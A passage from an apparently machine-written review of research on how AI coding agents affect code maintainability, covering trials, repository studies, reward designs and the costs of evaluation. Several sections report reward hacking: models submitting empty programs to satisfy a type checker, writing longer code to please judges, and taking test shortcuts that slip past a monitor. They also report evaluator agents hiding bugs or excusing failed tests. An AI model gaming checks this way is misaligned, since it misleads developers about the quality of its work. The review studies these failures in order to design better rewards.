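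A second analysis covered code from habitual AI users and adjusted for the first developer's skill in Java. CodeHealth after the second phase was slightly higher, by 0.10 points (0.02 to 0.19). The estimated time saving was 12.6%, but the interval ran from 46% faster to 33% slower.

The random assignment made the second developers comparable, but not the first ones. People who liked working with AI used it in the first phase, and that group included more Java beginners. Differences in the code could therefore come from the developers as well as from the use of AI. Also, only 75 of the 225 developers assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution. If bad code made some of the others give up, the completion times leave out the worst cases.

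There were small signs of trouble that might not show up in a single task. Developers who started from AI-assisted code made an already complex method worse in 55% of cases, compared with 31% in the other group, usually by adding another branch for the new filter. They also removed such methods more often (20% compared with 9%). One more branch makes little difference at first, but if each new filter adds one, the tenth might be much harder to add.

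The assistants in the trial date from late 2024. Most participants used GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor, and the researchers saw nobody hand the whole task to an autonomous agent. The trial therefore provides little evidence about code that today's agents write with light supervision, or about maintenance over months. Borg and colleagues call for new trials with agents and with maintainers who use AI themselves.

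### Projects that adopted Cursor

Delayed evaluation scores work by what happens to it in real use long after delivery. Real projects provide the months of use this requires, but outside a trial nobody assigns AI to teams at random. Teams that adopt it may differ from other teams in ways that also affect their code.

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, dealt with this by using a method called difference-in-differences. They studied Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Suppose the number of warnings from a code checker rises from 200 to 300 in projects that adopt Cursor, and from 200 to 230 in similar projects over the same months. The estimated effect is

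(300 − 200) − (230 − 200) = 70 extra warnings.

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general slowdown in open-source work. The remaining difference is Cursor's effect only if, without Cursor, the adopters would have changed about as much as the other projects.

The researchers found 806 GitHub projects that had added a Cursor configuration file between January 2024 and March 2025. They compared these with 1,380 projects that had similar recent activity but no such file, using monthly data up to August 2025 to estimate how each project that adopted Cursor would have developed without it. The intervals below are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

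| Outcome | Average change after adoption | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% | −5.6% to +11.6% |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | +4.4% to +58.4% |
| Warnings from SonarQube | +30.3% | +17.8% to +44.0% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | −2.0% to +16.8% |
| Total cognitive complexity | +41.6% | +27.5% to +57.4% |

The gain in speed was short. In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines as expected, but after two months the gain had disappeared. Warnings and complexity stayed high. (The paper's discussion puts the rise in complexity at about 25%, which doesn't match its own results table.)

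More warnings don't necessarily mean worse code, because a larger program usually has more of everything. When He and colleagues modelled how codebase size and the pace of work affect each other over time, Cursor had no significant effect of its own on warnings, but it still raised complexity by about 9%. They conclude that a large part of the extra warnings came from writing more code faster. The added code still needs upkeep, but each line isn't necessarily harder to maintain.

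Technical debt seems to explain only part of the lost speed. The researchers found that projects added fewer lines after their complexity had risen, but they estimate that complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel Cursor's boost, and it rose far less than that. They think many developers also became frustrated and stopped using the tool. The gain in speed persisted in months when developers were still editing their Cursor configuration, although people may also edit these files more when they are busy.

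The main weakness is that a team may start using Cursor because it is about to build something big, and the new work would raise lines, warnings and complexity all at once. Matching on past activity can't reveal such plans. The data also don't show which tasks Cursor did, or which model it used. A configuration file shows only that somebody tried the tool, and projects without one may have used other AI tools. This blurring of the two groups probably makes the estimates too small, and the rise in warnings and complexity was indeed larger where people who edited the Cursor files made at least 80% of the commits.

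This is fairly good evidence that early Cursor adopters ended up with larger and more complex codebases. It is weaker evidence that later changes took more work, because the study didn't measure how much work individual changes took.

### Problems that stay in the code

A more detailed approach tracks individual problems from the commit that introduced them. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 302,579 commits by five AI assistants in 6,299 public GitHub projects. They ran automatic code checkers on each changed file before and after the commit, attributed new problems on changed lines to the AI, and then checked whether those problems remained in the project's latest version.

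Claude Code wrote a typical example in ArchiveBox, a program for saving web pages:

```python
try:
    with open(json_path) as f:
        data = json.load(f)
except:
    pass
```

If the file is damaged, the program continues without the data and reports nothing. Someone fixed this bug within hours. In another project, a call to an undefined variable stayed in the code for 42 days.

About 9% of the AI commits introduced at least one problem. These commits introduced 484,366 problems in total, an average of 17.5 each, so the total is a poor guide to a typical commit. Almost 90% of the problems were code smells, such as unused variables. AI commits removed slightly more smells than they introduced (439,817 against 432,748), but they added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed.

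Of the problems that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still there in the latest version:

| Time since the AI introduced the problem | Share still present |
|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 22.8% |

If developers kept fixing problems at a steady pace, older problems would be much less likely to remain. The flat pattern suggests that most fixes happen early and that problems not fixed by then tend to stay. But each row covers different projects, and the older rows come from older models, so a change in the kind of code could hide a steady decline.

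The survival rate is also a loose measure of how much extra work a problem causes. A problem counts as gone if someone deletes the whole file, even if nobody meant to fix it. An unused variable may stay for a year without bothering anyone, and Sjøberg and colleagues found that none of the smells they tested was associated with extra effort after adjustment. In manual checks, the automatic method was right about survival in roughly 85% of cases.

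Most importantly, the study does not compare AI code with human code. Liu and colleagues left out this comparison because developers often use AI without leaving a trace, so nobody can be sure which commits are purely human. They identified AI commits by explicit marks, such as a bot's name or a line crediting an AI as co-author. These marks reliably show that AI was involved, but a person may have written part of the commit, and code pasted from a chat window usually has no mark.

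Comparing the assistants is difficult for a similar reason. The share of commits with a new problem ranged from 7.5% for GitHub Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini, but people may use these tools for different work. The study therefore shows that problems from AI commits can persist, but not that they persist longer than those from human commits or that one assistant writes better code than another.

### How long AI-written lines last

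Other researchers do compare agents with people, by measuring how long the lines of code each writes stay unchanged. If agents' code is poor, developers should have to change it sooner than code written by people. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines for at least five months. The lines came from 2,794 accepted pull requests (proposed sets of changes) in 215 projects.

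A hazard ratio compares how likely two groups of still-unchanged lines are to change at any given moment. The reported ratio for agents against humans in the same projects was 0.83 (0.75 to 0.93), so agents' lines changed at a rate about 17% lower. The difference came mainly from Copilot and Codex. Lines by Devin, which works more autonomously, changed at about the same rate as human lines.

This result gives every pull request equal weight. Suppose an agent makes ten pull requests. One adds 5,000 lines, which a formatting tool changes within a week, and the other nine add 50 lines each, which nobody touches. Then 92% of the agent's lines change within a week, but only 10% of its pull requests do. When Rahman and colleagues gave every line equal weight instead, the difference between agents and humans was no longer significant.

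The same team tested how much such choices matter in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), which combines several measurement choices into 88 analyses. Lines from closely supervised agents, mostly Copilot, lasted at least as long as human ones in nearly every analysis. For Devin, the result depended on the statistical method. In comparisons across projects, 15 of 22 analyses found that its lines changed sooner than human ones when each line was treated as independent evidence. Only three did after accounting for how lines in the same project often change together, and random labels would produce about as many.

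This helps explain why published studies disagree. According to Rahman and colleagues, one earlier study found that lines written by humans outlast those written by every agent it covered, while another found no significant difference in lifetime but more bug fixes to agents' code. The reasons for a change are also easy to misread. One simple method tries to detect security work by searching for words such as "auth", but "auth" also occurs in "Co-authored-by", a line that often credits an AI assistant, so the search produced a difference between agent and human code that didn't exist.

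Authorship is uncertain here too. In a check of 325 pull requests attributed to agents, the agent had written all the substantial changes in 67%. People had written some of them in another 22% and all of them in 6%, and the rest were unclear. These studies also include only accepted code. Maintainers in METR's study rejected many patches that passed their tests, so accepted code probably makes agents' work look better than it is.

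How long a line of code survives is a poor proxy for maintainability, even when it is measured perfectly. A line may survive because it is correct, because nobody uses the feature, or because the code is so confusing that developers prefer to work around it. Changing a line can also be a sign of good design. For example, adding Norway to a shipping table changes the line that holds the rates, as its author intended.

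### Later bug fixes

Bugs are closer to what maintainers care about. SZZ, a common method for tracing bugs, starts from a commit that fixes a bug and looks for the earlier commit that last changed the faulty lines. Using this method, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests contained a lower share of bug-causing commits than humans' pull requests did.

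The comparison depends on who gets which tasks. Suppose simple changes cause a later bug 5% of the time and hard ones 20%, whoever makes them. If 80% of the agents' tasks are simple but only 40% of the humans' are, then

agents = 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%

humans = 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20% = 14%

Even if agents and humans are equally good at every kind of task, agents can look much better when teams give them the easier work, or worse when teams give them the harder work. Comparing similar changes in the same project would help. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) partly does this by comparing follow-up fixes to agent and human pull requests under the same conditions.

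The share of bug-causing commits in the first study also fell over time. The agents may have been improving, but people have also had less time to find bugs in recent code, which alone can produce a decline. A fair comparison follows every change for the same length of time, so it can't include the newest changes until that time has passed.

### Industry data and a failed experiment

Much of the worry that AI code is disposable comes from GitClear, a company that analyses code histories. According to Rahman and colleagues, GitClear examined about 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023 and reported that developers were reverting or rewriting a growing share of new lines within two weeks as AI assistants spread. According to Kadam, GitClear also found that copied code was becoming more common and that developers were moving and reorganising less code.

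GitClear's trends cover a lot of code, but they compare one year with another, not AI code with human code. Between 2020 and 2023, the mix of projects and developers could have changed, as could the way teams worked. Lines rewritten within two weeks may be quick experiments rather than mistakes. The Cursor study, which had a comparison group, found no clear rise in duplication. GitClear's figures are therefore a reason to investigate, but only weak evidence that AI caused the change.

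According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Still Thinks Long-Running Coding Agents Stink*, a team at the company HumanLayer let agents develop a codebase for three or four months with light supervision. The team deliberately left questionable code in place to see whether the agents could recover. The code grew to between 30,000 and 40,000 lines, including a very complicated arrangement of four processes that exchanged messages in several ways. The team eventually abandoned the codebase.

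Founder Dex Horthy attributes the failure to agents copying patterns from the existing code, so that one poor decision leads to more. This fits the python-unidiff case, in which an agent repeated its own mistake in the next request. But HumanLayer sells tools for supervising coding agents, and nobody built the same product with closer supervision for comparison. The account shows that an agent-run codebase can fail this way, but not how often, or whether the agents would have managed if the team had removed the questionable code early.

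### Why delayed results are always about old models

All of these studies describe models that developers have since replaced:

| Evidence | Date of the newest code | Age in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Echoes of AI* trial | January 2025 | 23 months |
| Cursor adoption | August 2025 | 16 months |
| Survival of agents' lines | About August 2025 | 16 months |
| AI-introduced problems tracked for over nine months | About June 2025 | 18 months |

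Researchers could shorten part of this delay by analysing and publishing their data faster, but they can't shorten the follow-up time. Suppose they need two months to collect enough code from a new model, six months to see what happens to that code, and four months to analyse and publish the results. The model will be a year old when the results appear. Even with instant publication, nobody can observe the six-month consequences of a model that came out three months ago.

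A shorter follow-up reduces the delay but changes what the study measures. Two weeks are enough to catch obvious mistakes and reverted changes, but the problems caused by a poor design may appear only when the code has to support a fifth country or a third carrier.

A year matters because coding agents change quickly. Structural erosion was lower in Kadam's October results than in the original SlopCodeBench study. Differences between the two studies may partly explain the fall, but it is still risky to assume that old results apply. Results can change even within one dataset. Over the whole study period, Devin's lines of code lasted about as long as human-written lines, but among pull requests accepted after mid-May 2025, Devin's lasted longer.

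Better models may write cleaner code, but teams may respond by giving them larger tasks and reviewing less of their work, so the old results aren't necessarily too pessimistic. In late 2024, the developers in the RecipeFinder trial guided their assistants through a small feature. A team that now lets an agent build a whole program could get better or worse results.

The maintainers change as well. In the data that Rahman and colleagues studied, people made most of the later changes to agents' code, whichever way the researchers counted them. If agents take over more of this work, code that was awkward for people in 2025 may become easy to change, while other weaknesses may matter more. Old records are still useful for checking whether quick measures predict later maintenance effort, but they can't directly show how much work today's code will cause next year.

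## What happens when code quality is put into the reward

It isn't practical to delay training for a year to see how easy a patch is to maintain, so the reward has to be based on something measurable as soon as the agent finishes. Usually the reward is still based on correctness alone, as in *Maco-RL* (2026), a training recipe from November.

Some researchers have tried adding code quality to the reward. Kadam reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code, 124 of which train the model. Most of the 124 target speed or security, and only a minority target readability or maintainability. Only 15 measured any quality they weren't targeting, so we usually don't know whether improving one quality made another worse.

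### Adding a type checker

REAL, a method introduced by Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, is the clearest attempt in Kadam's review to train for maintainability and security together with correctness. For maintainability it relies on MyPy, a tool that reads Python code without running it and checks that the types of values fit together. MyPy reports an error if, for instance, a function doesn't declare what it returns, or tries to divide a piece of text by a number. The reward for a program is

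reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × share of unit tests passed

Quality is 1 if MyPy finds no errors and 0 otherwise. REAL averages the two parts (α = 0.5). A program that doesn't run gets −1.

Yao and colleagues trained three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder on 2,038 short programming problems and tested them on 519 others. These are the results for the largest, with 7 billion parameters:

| Training | Passes all tests | No MyPy errors | Both |
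|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| None, but asked for maintainable code | 56.5% | 23.1% | 16.0% |
| Imitating good solutions | 52.6% | 86.9% | 46.6% |
| Reward for tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| Reward for MyPy only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| Combined reward | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

The combined reward produced far more programs that met both standards, with no loss of correctness compared with rewarding tests alone. The tests-only reward left the MyPy results almost unchanged.

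A parallel experiment measured security on database query tasks, where careless code lets an attacker alter the query by typing something unexpected into a form. Before training, 88.2% of the 7B model's programs passed the security check. After training on tests alone, only 5.9% passed, although more programs returned correct results. After training with the combined reward, all the programs passed. The checker is deliberately strict and may have flagged some safe programs, but a fall this large suggests that training on tests can destroy a quality the tests don't cover.

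Rewarding quality alone can fail just as badly. In early experiments on another dataset, the model learned to submit empty programs or only comments, which gave a checker nothing to flag. In the MyPy experiments, 99.8% of the smallest model's programs had no type errors after training, but it passed the tests on only 4.4% of problems, down from 19.7%. The two larger models' pass rates fell by only about three percentage points, presumably because a stronger model can satisfy MyPy by adding a few annotations while keeping its code working.

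Averaging the two parts doesn't remove the problem entirely. A program that passes every test but lacks one annotation scores 0.5. So does an empty program, if it counts as running, because MyPy finds no errors in it. A program that has full annotations but passes only eight of ten tests scores 0.9.

MyPy also covers only a small part of maintainability. Both shipping functions would pass after a few small additions, mainly type annotations, because MyPy doesn't check for repeated rules. Since Yao and colleagues used the same checker for the reward and the evaluation, their results don't show whether the code improved in any other way. Kadam gives examples of automated tools rating code much better than a person would. In one study, practically empty output received a perfect Maintainability Index and no code smells. In another, reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had satisfied the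 code analyser CodeQL.

### Putting correctness first

A safer way to combine the signals is to reward quality only in correct programs. Masud and colleagues describe one such method, Posterior-GRPO, which counts a learned preference score only if the code passes its tests.

Choosing the weights carefully has a similar effect. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a correct patch 3 points. The quality of the agent's own tests adds between −0.5 and 1.5 points, and good working habits add at most 0.6. The worst correct attempt therefore scores 2.5 and the best incorrect one 2.1, so an incorrect patch can never outscore a correct one.

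The same weighted reward could include a term for maintainability, which Mohsin and colleagues did not measure. Their reward term for tests is also relevant, because undetected mistakes seem to cause most of the harm that agents' code does to later agents. They make faulty variants of the agent's patch and reward the agent for writing tests that fail on them. On a fixed set of repairs, the trained agent's tests rejected 87.4% of the incorrect ones, up from 73.0% before this stage of training. The share of issues it resolved at the first attempt rose from 35.2% to 43.0%.

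A small quality term can have a large influence when every rollout passes the tests. Suppose the reward is 1 for passing the tests plus 0.1 for stating each country's rate only once. All eight rollouts pass, four with the table and four with the copied rules. The average reward is 1.05, so the rollouts with the table have an advantage of +0.05 and those with the copied rules have −0.05. Many training algorithms then divide by the standard deviation of the group, which is also 0.05 here, so the advantages become +1 and −1. The model learns as strongly from the quality term as it would from a difference in correctness, which helps only if the quality judgement is right.

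*Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) introduces Gagar, a method that compares the rollouts that pass the tests and shifts credit towards the better ones, while keeping the total the same. In the earlier example, where two of eight rollouts passed and each had an advantage of +0.75, the better one might get +1.0 and the other +0.5. In experiments with two versions of MiMo-V2.6, Gagar made training more stable, improved pass rates late in training and reduced the number of turns and tokens the agents used. These are gains in correctness and efficiency, so it is still unclear whether the code is easier to change. But the method shows that large-scale training can reward some passing solutions more than others.

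### Learned judges of maintainability

A reward model is a model trained to score answers the way people would. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, built a family of them for code, with readability and maintainability as one of five criteria. Most of the examples for this criterion come from real projects. The researchers looked for commits that changed a single file, used AI models to pick out the ones with one clear purpose, and treated the version after the commit as better than the version before it. The reward model gives each version a score, r, and training adjusts the scores to make this probability high:

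probability that the new version is better = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_new − r_old))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. A short instruction tells the model which criterion to apply.

The largest Themis model picked the better version in 87.6% of 1,499 test pairs for readability and maintainability. The best existing reward model scored 75.5%, and several did only slightly better than guessing. But about nine in ten of these pairs come from commits that AI models had classified as style improvements, so the test mainly measures whether a model can recognise a cleanup. Nobody checked whether the cleanup made the next change easier. The training commits also date from before March 2019, so they contain few examples of the habits peculiar to AI agents.

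Paul and colleagues also tested the models on pairs of correct and incorrect programs that had been altered to fool a judge. The largest model was right 81 to 83% of the time, better than any other model they tested. A model in training could still exploit its many errors. The researchers consider Themis a viable source of rewards but do not report training a code-writing model with it.

Other judges have been used in training, but independent checks are rare. In CodeUltraFeedback, one of the methods Kadam reviews, GPT-3.5 both labelled the training data and judged the results. A model can do well on such a test by learning to produce what the judge scores highly. Judges vary widely in how closely their scores match people's. Kadam cites one whose readability scores for Python were practically uncorrelated with human ratings (0.02), while the scores from his own judge, Claude Opus 5.5, had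 a correlation of 0.79 with his own ratings.

The best-documented case of a judge used as a reward concerns web pages. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, Alibaba's Qwen team trained models with judges that examined the source code, screenshots, or both. The models learned to write increasingly long code because length raised the score, which is a worse result for a team that has to maintain the pages. The researchers then built a judge that grades how the page behaves when it clicks buttons and fills in forms in a browser. With this judge, code length stayed stable. In a separate experiment, they used it to choose training examples, and the model's score in human evaluations rose from 78 to 84. Those evaluations provide an independent check, which is rare for a judge-based training signal, but they covered how the pages look and work, not how easy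 they are to change.

### Qwen's three demands on a reward

*The Verification Horizon* sets three demands for a good reward. Scalability means that the reward is cheap enough to compute for every attempt in training. Faithfulness is how much of what the user really wants it captures. Robustness means that it remains accurate when a model is trained to maximise it. According to the Qwen team, most existing signals meet only two of the three:

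| Signal | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Yes | Only in part | Fairly |
| AI judges | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human experts | No | Yes | Yes |

MyPy is scalable but measures little of what makes code maintainable. The empty programs also show that it isn't robust on its own. The Qwen team argues that no fixed reward will work indefinitely, because a stronger model will find weaknesses that a weaker one missed. Developers therefore have to keep improving the reward during training.

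Their monitoring experiment illustrates this. Some agents pass the tests by taking shortcuts, such as finding an existing solution instead of working one out. The researchers blocked the known shortcuts in advance, but the model found others. They then added a monitor that read the record of each attempt, including the commands and the files opened, and lowered the reward for suspicious steps. Periodically, an AI reviewer searched recent attempts for new kinds of shortcut and added them to the monitor's list.

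The table shows the average over three versions of SWE-bench. The total is the sum of the two rows above it.

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The monitored model scored almost eight points lower on the tests, but it solved about 50% more tasks without a detected shortcut. Without the monitor, the test score could stay high late in training even as the number of clean solutions fell sharply. The same monitor was used to set the penalty and to count clean solutions, so any shortcut it can't recognise appears in the table as a clean pass. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a reward for maintainability would need this kind of protection, because a model that learns to get around the tests may also learn to get around a quality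 check.

The Qwen team also turned users' reactions into a training signal. They used about 125,000 conversations that senior engineers at the company had with a coding assistant during their daily work. An AI judge checked each user reply for signs of approval or rejection. For example, a request to undo a change counts as rejection, and moving on to a new requirement can count as approval. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Training then made the approved work more likely and the rejected work less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the model.

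Compared with imitating the same conversations, this raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 54.2% to 59.8%, and on an internal benchmark from 14.8% to 28.1%. The simpler method of removing the rejected passages from the training data did worse than imitating everything, so even rejected work seems to contain useful material.

Users' reactions could provide some information about maintainability, since someone who asks for a small change and gets a huge patch may well object. But execution errors and misunderstandings made up 78% of the complaints in these conversations, and the benchmarks measured whether the agent completed tasks and followed instructions. Reactions in the same conversation also come too early to reflect problems that appear months later.

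### Judging whole codebases

When an agent writes a complete program from a description, a fixed set of tests may miss much of what matters. For such tasks, the Qwen team uses a second agent to evaluate the result. This evaluator turns the description into a checklist, inspects the finished codebase, writes and runs its own tests, and gives an overall score.

Early versions of the evaluator often judged the code just by reading it. Some repaired bugs before grading, which hid the bugs, and others excused failed tests. When the evaluator had to choose the best of up to four codebases, better instructions raised the share of choices that agreed with the projects' original tests from 57.9% to 67.4%, but an even longer list of rules lowered it to 59.6%.

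The researchers then used the evaluator's scores to choose training examples. The model scored 11.4 before training.

| Training examples | Number | Best score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 9,139 | 21.6 |
| Chosen by the evaluator | 9,139 | 23.5 |
| All available examples | 19,050 | 24.8 |

With equal amounts of data, training on the evaluator's selection gave results about two points better. Training on all the data worked even better but took more training. The evaluator is therefore most useful when a developer can train on only part of the data.

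The researchers treat the evaluator's overall score as a measure of code quality, but they chose the evaluator's instructions by how well that score agreed with unit tests. Marking down a working program for poor structure would count as an error, so this selection could remove the judgements that a maintainability reward needs. A better check would be to compare the scores with how easily other agents extend the programs.

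### Is training better than picking the best of several answers?

Many methods for improving code use several model calls per task, and extra calls help even without a special method. Suppose a model writes clean code 30% of the time, and a method that uses four calls raises this to 60%. Four independent attempts without the method would include at least one clean solution with a probability of 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, so anyone who can recognise a clean solution would do better by picking one from those four attempts.

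Kadam used this simple alternative, called best-of-n sampling, as the baseline in a large experiment. The model writes several solutions, a program discards those that fail the example tests in the task, and the solution with the fewest warnings from automatic code checkers wins. Kadam compared it with prompting for quality, planning, self-correction, a separate reviewer, and retrieval of style guides and secure examples, allowing four model calls for each method. He used measures that the selection did not optimise, such as complexity, AI judges' scores and security tests. Best-of-n was as good as or better than each method in 13 to 16 of 16 comparisons.

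He then tested 66 published techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B. Of these, 51 improved the quality they were designed for compared with a single answer. But only one was clearly better than best-of-n (at about four calls) on its main target, while 22 were clearly worse and 43 were too close to call. Chance alone would produce about two clear wins in 66 comparisons, so the one success may be luck.

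The comparison somewhat favored best-of-n over techniques that aim at readability and maintainability, because Kadam measured this target with Pylint and best-of-n also used Pylint's warnings to choose its answers. Trained models were also at a disadvantage because most of them need only one call per answer once they are trained, while best-of-n used four. When Kadam compared the ten training techniques with the best of two answers, three did better on every measure of their target, while none had done so against the best of four. A model that does as well in one call as another does in two would still save a lot of computing over time.

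Kadam also trained two Gemma models himself, rewarding only programs that passed the tests and produced no warnings. With four attempts per task, these models had 13.6 and 14.9 fewer maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines than the untrained models had with a single attempt. Using best-of-four on the untrained models removed only 7 to 8 warnings per 1,000 lines. The training clearly reduced warnings, and neither model began writing trivial code, but none of the trained models was clearly better than best-of-n on complexity, judges' scores or security tests. The larger model lost almost eight points on one older correctness benchmark, though it did no worse on programming contests held after its training data ended.

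REAL fits this pattern. Before training, its 7B model produced code without type errors 15.8% of the time. Choosing from four independent attempts would raise this to about 50% at most, while training raised it to 92.3%. A few extra attempts can't explain a gain that large, but the gain shows only that the code passes MyPy's type checks more often.

Most claims of better code in this field therefore still need a comparison with best-of-n using the same amount of compute, and a measure that was not used in training or selection. Most tasks in Kadam's study are single functions, and its measures of maintainability are warnings, complexity and opinions rather than later changes to the code. The study might therefore show no benefit from a technique that improves the design of large programs. A technique that only reduces warnings may also do little for later work, because the evidence that such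 measures predict success on later tasks is weak.

### Rewarding later changes

The most direct reward would come from later changes to the code, but no published training run seems to use one. Masud and colleagues group the rewards in their survey into five types, none of which is based on later changes: running the code, similarity to a reference, success in finding relevant code, test coverage, and learned preferences. Kadam's list of signals, which covers studies up to October 2026, has no category for later changes either.

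AI companies publish little about how they train for code quality, so some may be rewarding it privately. Their published work suggests that the problem is still open. *The Verification Horizon*, a paper from the Qwen team, notes in its conclusion that a bug fix can address the root cause or just suppress the symptoms, and that current pass-or-fail rewards don't distinguish between the two. The paper lists this as a direction for future work.

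A simple version might work like this. Once a patch passes its tests, a fresh agent attempts three later requests on the new code, and the reward is

reward = 1 + 0.5 × share of later requests solved with all earlier tests still passing

A patch that fails its own tests gets 0. If the fresh agent adds three new countries to the shipping table without a mistake, the patch with the table gets 1.5. If the agent misses one of the copied rules while adding the third country, the patch with the copied rules gets 1.33. The algorithm would then favor the table, even though no one defined good structure.

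Such a reward might mostly teach the model to leave no undetected mistakes, since *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* traces the harm in short sequences to inherited test failures. That is worth learning, but stronger tests could teach much of it without any later requests. The later requests would reward good structure as well only if they were as demanding as those in a well-designed paired experiment.

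## What each design costs, and how quick measures can be checked against slow ones

If a reward depends on three later requests, an agent has to attempt three more tasks for every patch scored. An AI judge can grade the same patch for a fraction of a cent, while a single later change by a human developer costs hundreds of dollars. The judge's scores are useful only if they predict the results of the more expensive measures.

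### What one score costs

Orlanski and colleagues report the most detailed costs. Running a model once through all 36 SlopCodeBench problems, which have 196 checkpoints in total, cost from $37.17 with GPT 5.3 Spark to $620.80 with Claude Opus 4.6. That is about $1 to $17 per problem, or $0.19 to $3.17 per checkpoint. The average checkpoint took 2.4 to 31.4 minutes, depending on the model, so a whole problem takes about 15 minutes to three hours.

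Checkpoints at the end of a problem cost 2.2 times as much on average as those at the start, so long chains are disproportionately expensive. Suppose the first checkpoint costs $1, the fifth costs $2.20, and the cost rises by the same amount each time. Five checkpoints then cost $8 in total. Ten would cost $23.50 if the cost kept rising at that rate, almost three times as much for twice the length.

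Chen and colleagues report SWE-CI's token use but not its cost in dollars. Running 20 models on 100 tasks took more than 10 billion tokens, or at least 5 million per task for each model. SlopCodeBench's totals imply a price of about $0.12 per million tokens for Kimi K2.6 and at most $1.63 for Claude Opus 4.6. At those prices, a SWE-CI task costs very roughly between 60 cents and $8. A task can still take a long time, because each of up to 20 rounds may include an hour of testing.

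Multi-step SWE gives agents 10 to 60 hours per chain, with a median of 16. One attempt at all 69 chains has a budget of 1,298 hours, so the full study, with nine models and four attempts each, allowed up to about 46,700 hours. In practice, agents stopped much earlier, and Zeng and colleagues report a median of 45 minutes for each step after the first. Running the agents in SlopCodeBench cost 2 to 35 cents a minute. At that rate, a 45-minute step would cost $1 to $16 and an average chain roughly $9 to $130, but this is only an extrapolation, since the models and tasks differ.

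For human review, METR paid its maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. Assuming half an hour per review and $100 an hour, which are not METR's figures, each review would cost $50 and the study's 343 reviews about $17,000.

Building the tasks can cost more than running them. FrontierCode's maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, or $4,000 at the same assumed rate. A benchmark can spread that cost over many models, but 5,600 training tasks at this price would cost more than $22 million. Building tasks automatically is cheaper but discards most of the candidates. Chen and colleagues started with 8,311 candidate pairs of versions for SWE-CI, and only 137 passed the automatic filters.

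The table compares the designs, using $100 an hour for people and SlopCodeBench's prices where a study gives none. A score means one result for one patch, program or chain.

| Design | Delay | Cost per score | What it measures | Main source of error | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static measures | Seconds | Well under 1 cent | Length and structure of the code | Weak link to later work | Training, but only alongside tests |
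| AI judge with a checklist | Seconds to minutes | 0.3 cents, plus 25 cents per task for the checklist | A forecast of what will matter later | Poor checklist items and bias | Training and model comparison |
| Maintainer's review | Days | About $50 | An expert's forecast | Reviewers' inconsistency | Audit and small comparisons |
| Multi-session task | 15 minutes to 60 hours | $1 to $130 | How well an agent extends its own code | Hard requests and old bugs that look like bad structure | Model comparison |
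| Replayed history | Hours to a day | $0.60 to $8 | Progress towards a known later version | Memorised projects | Model comparison |
| Paired experiment | Minutes to hours | $0.40 to $6.30 per pair of later tasks | Extra difficulty from inherited code | Chance differences between runs | Model comparison and samples during training |
| Human trial | Months | About $250 per later change | Time people need | Few participants with unequal skills | Audit |
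| Project records | Six months or more | Mostly analysts' time | What happened in real use | Unequal tasks and outdated models | Audit |

### How many runs a comparison needs

One score says little, because agents vary from run to run. Suppose researchers want to detect a difference of 5.6 percentage points, the average loss that *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* found on new tasks. If they run different tasks from each starting point, the usual formula is

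runs per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

An arm is one side of the comparison, p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and d is the difference between them. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With success rates of 52.8% and 47.2%,

runs per arm = 7.84 × (0.249 + 0.249) / 0.056² ≈ 1,250

or 2,500 runs in total. Pairing reduces this number, because the difficulty of the task cancels out. If q is the share of pairs in which only one of the two runs succeeds,

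pairs = 7.84 × (q − d²) / d²

With q at one fifth, this gives 7.84 × (0.20 − 0.003) / 0.056² ≈ 500 pairs, or 1,000 runs. One fifth is realistic, since 412 of the 1,996 pairs in the same study disagreed on the stricter measure, which also requires earlier tests to pass.

| Difference to detect | Runs per arm, unpaired | Pairs, if a fifth disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 200 | 70 |
| 5.6 points | 1,250 | 500 |
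| 2 points | 9,800 | 3,900 |
| 1 point | 39,200 | 15,700 |

At SlopCodeBench's prices, 500 pairs of later tasks cost between $200 and about $3,200, excluding the cost of producing the inherited code. Paying maintainers to review 1,000 patches would cost $50,000. With 100 pairs, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. Most research groups can't detect a difference of one point, which is about what Cuadron and Gupta found for working code.

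These formulas treat every task as independent evidence. Tasks from the same repository share its structure, tests and quirks, so they partly repeat each other. The usual correction multiplies both sample sizes by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

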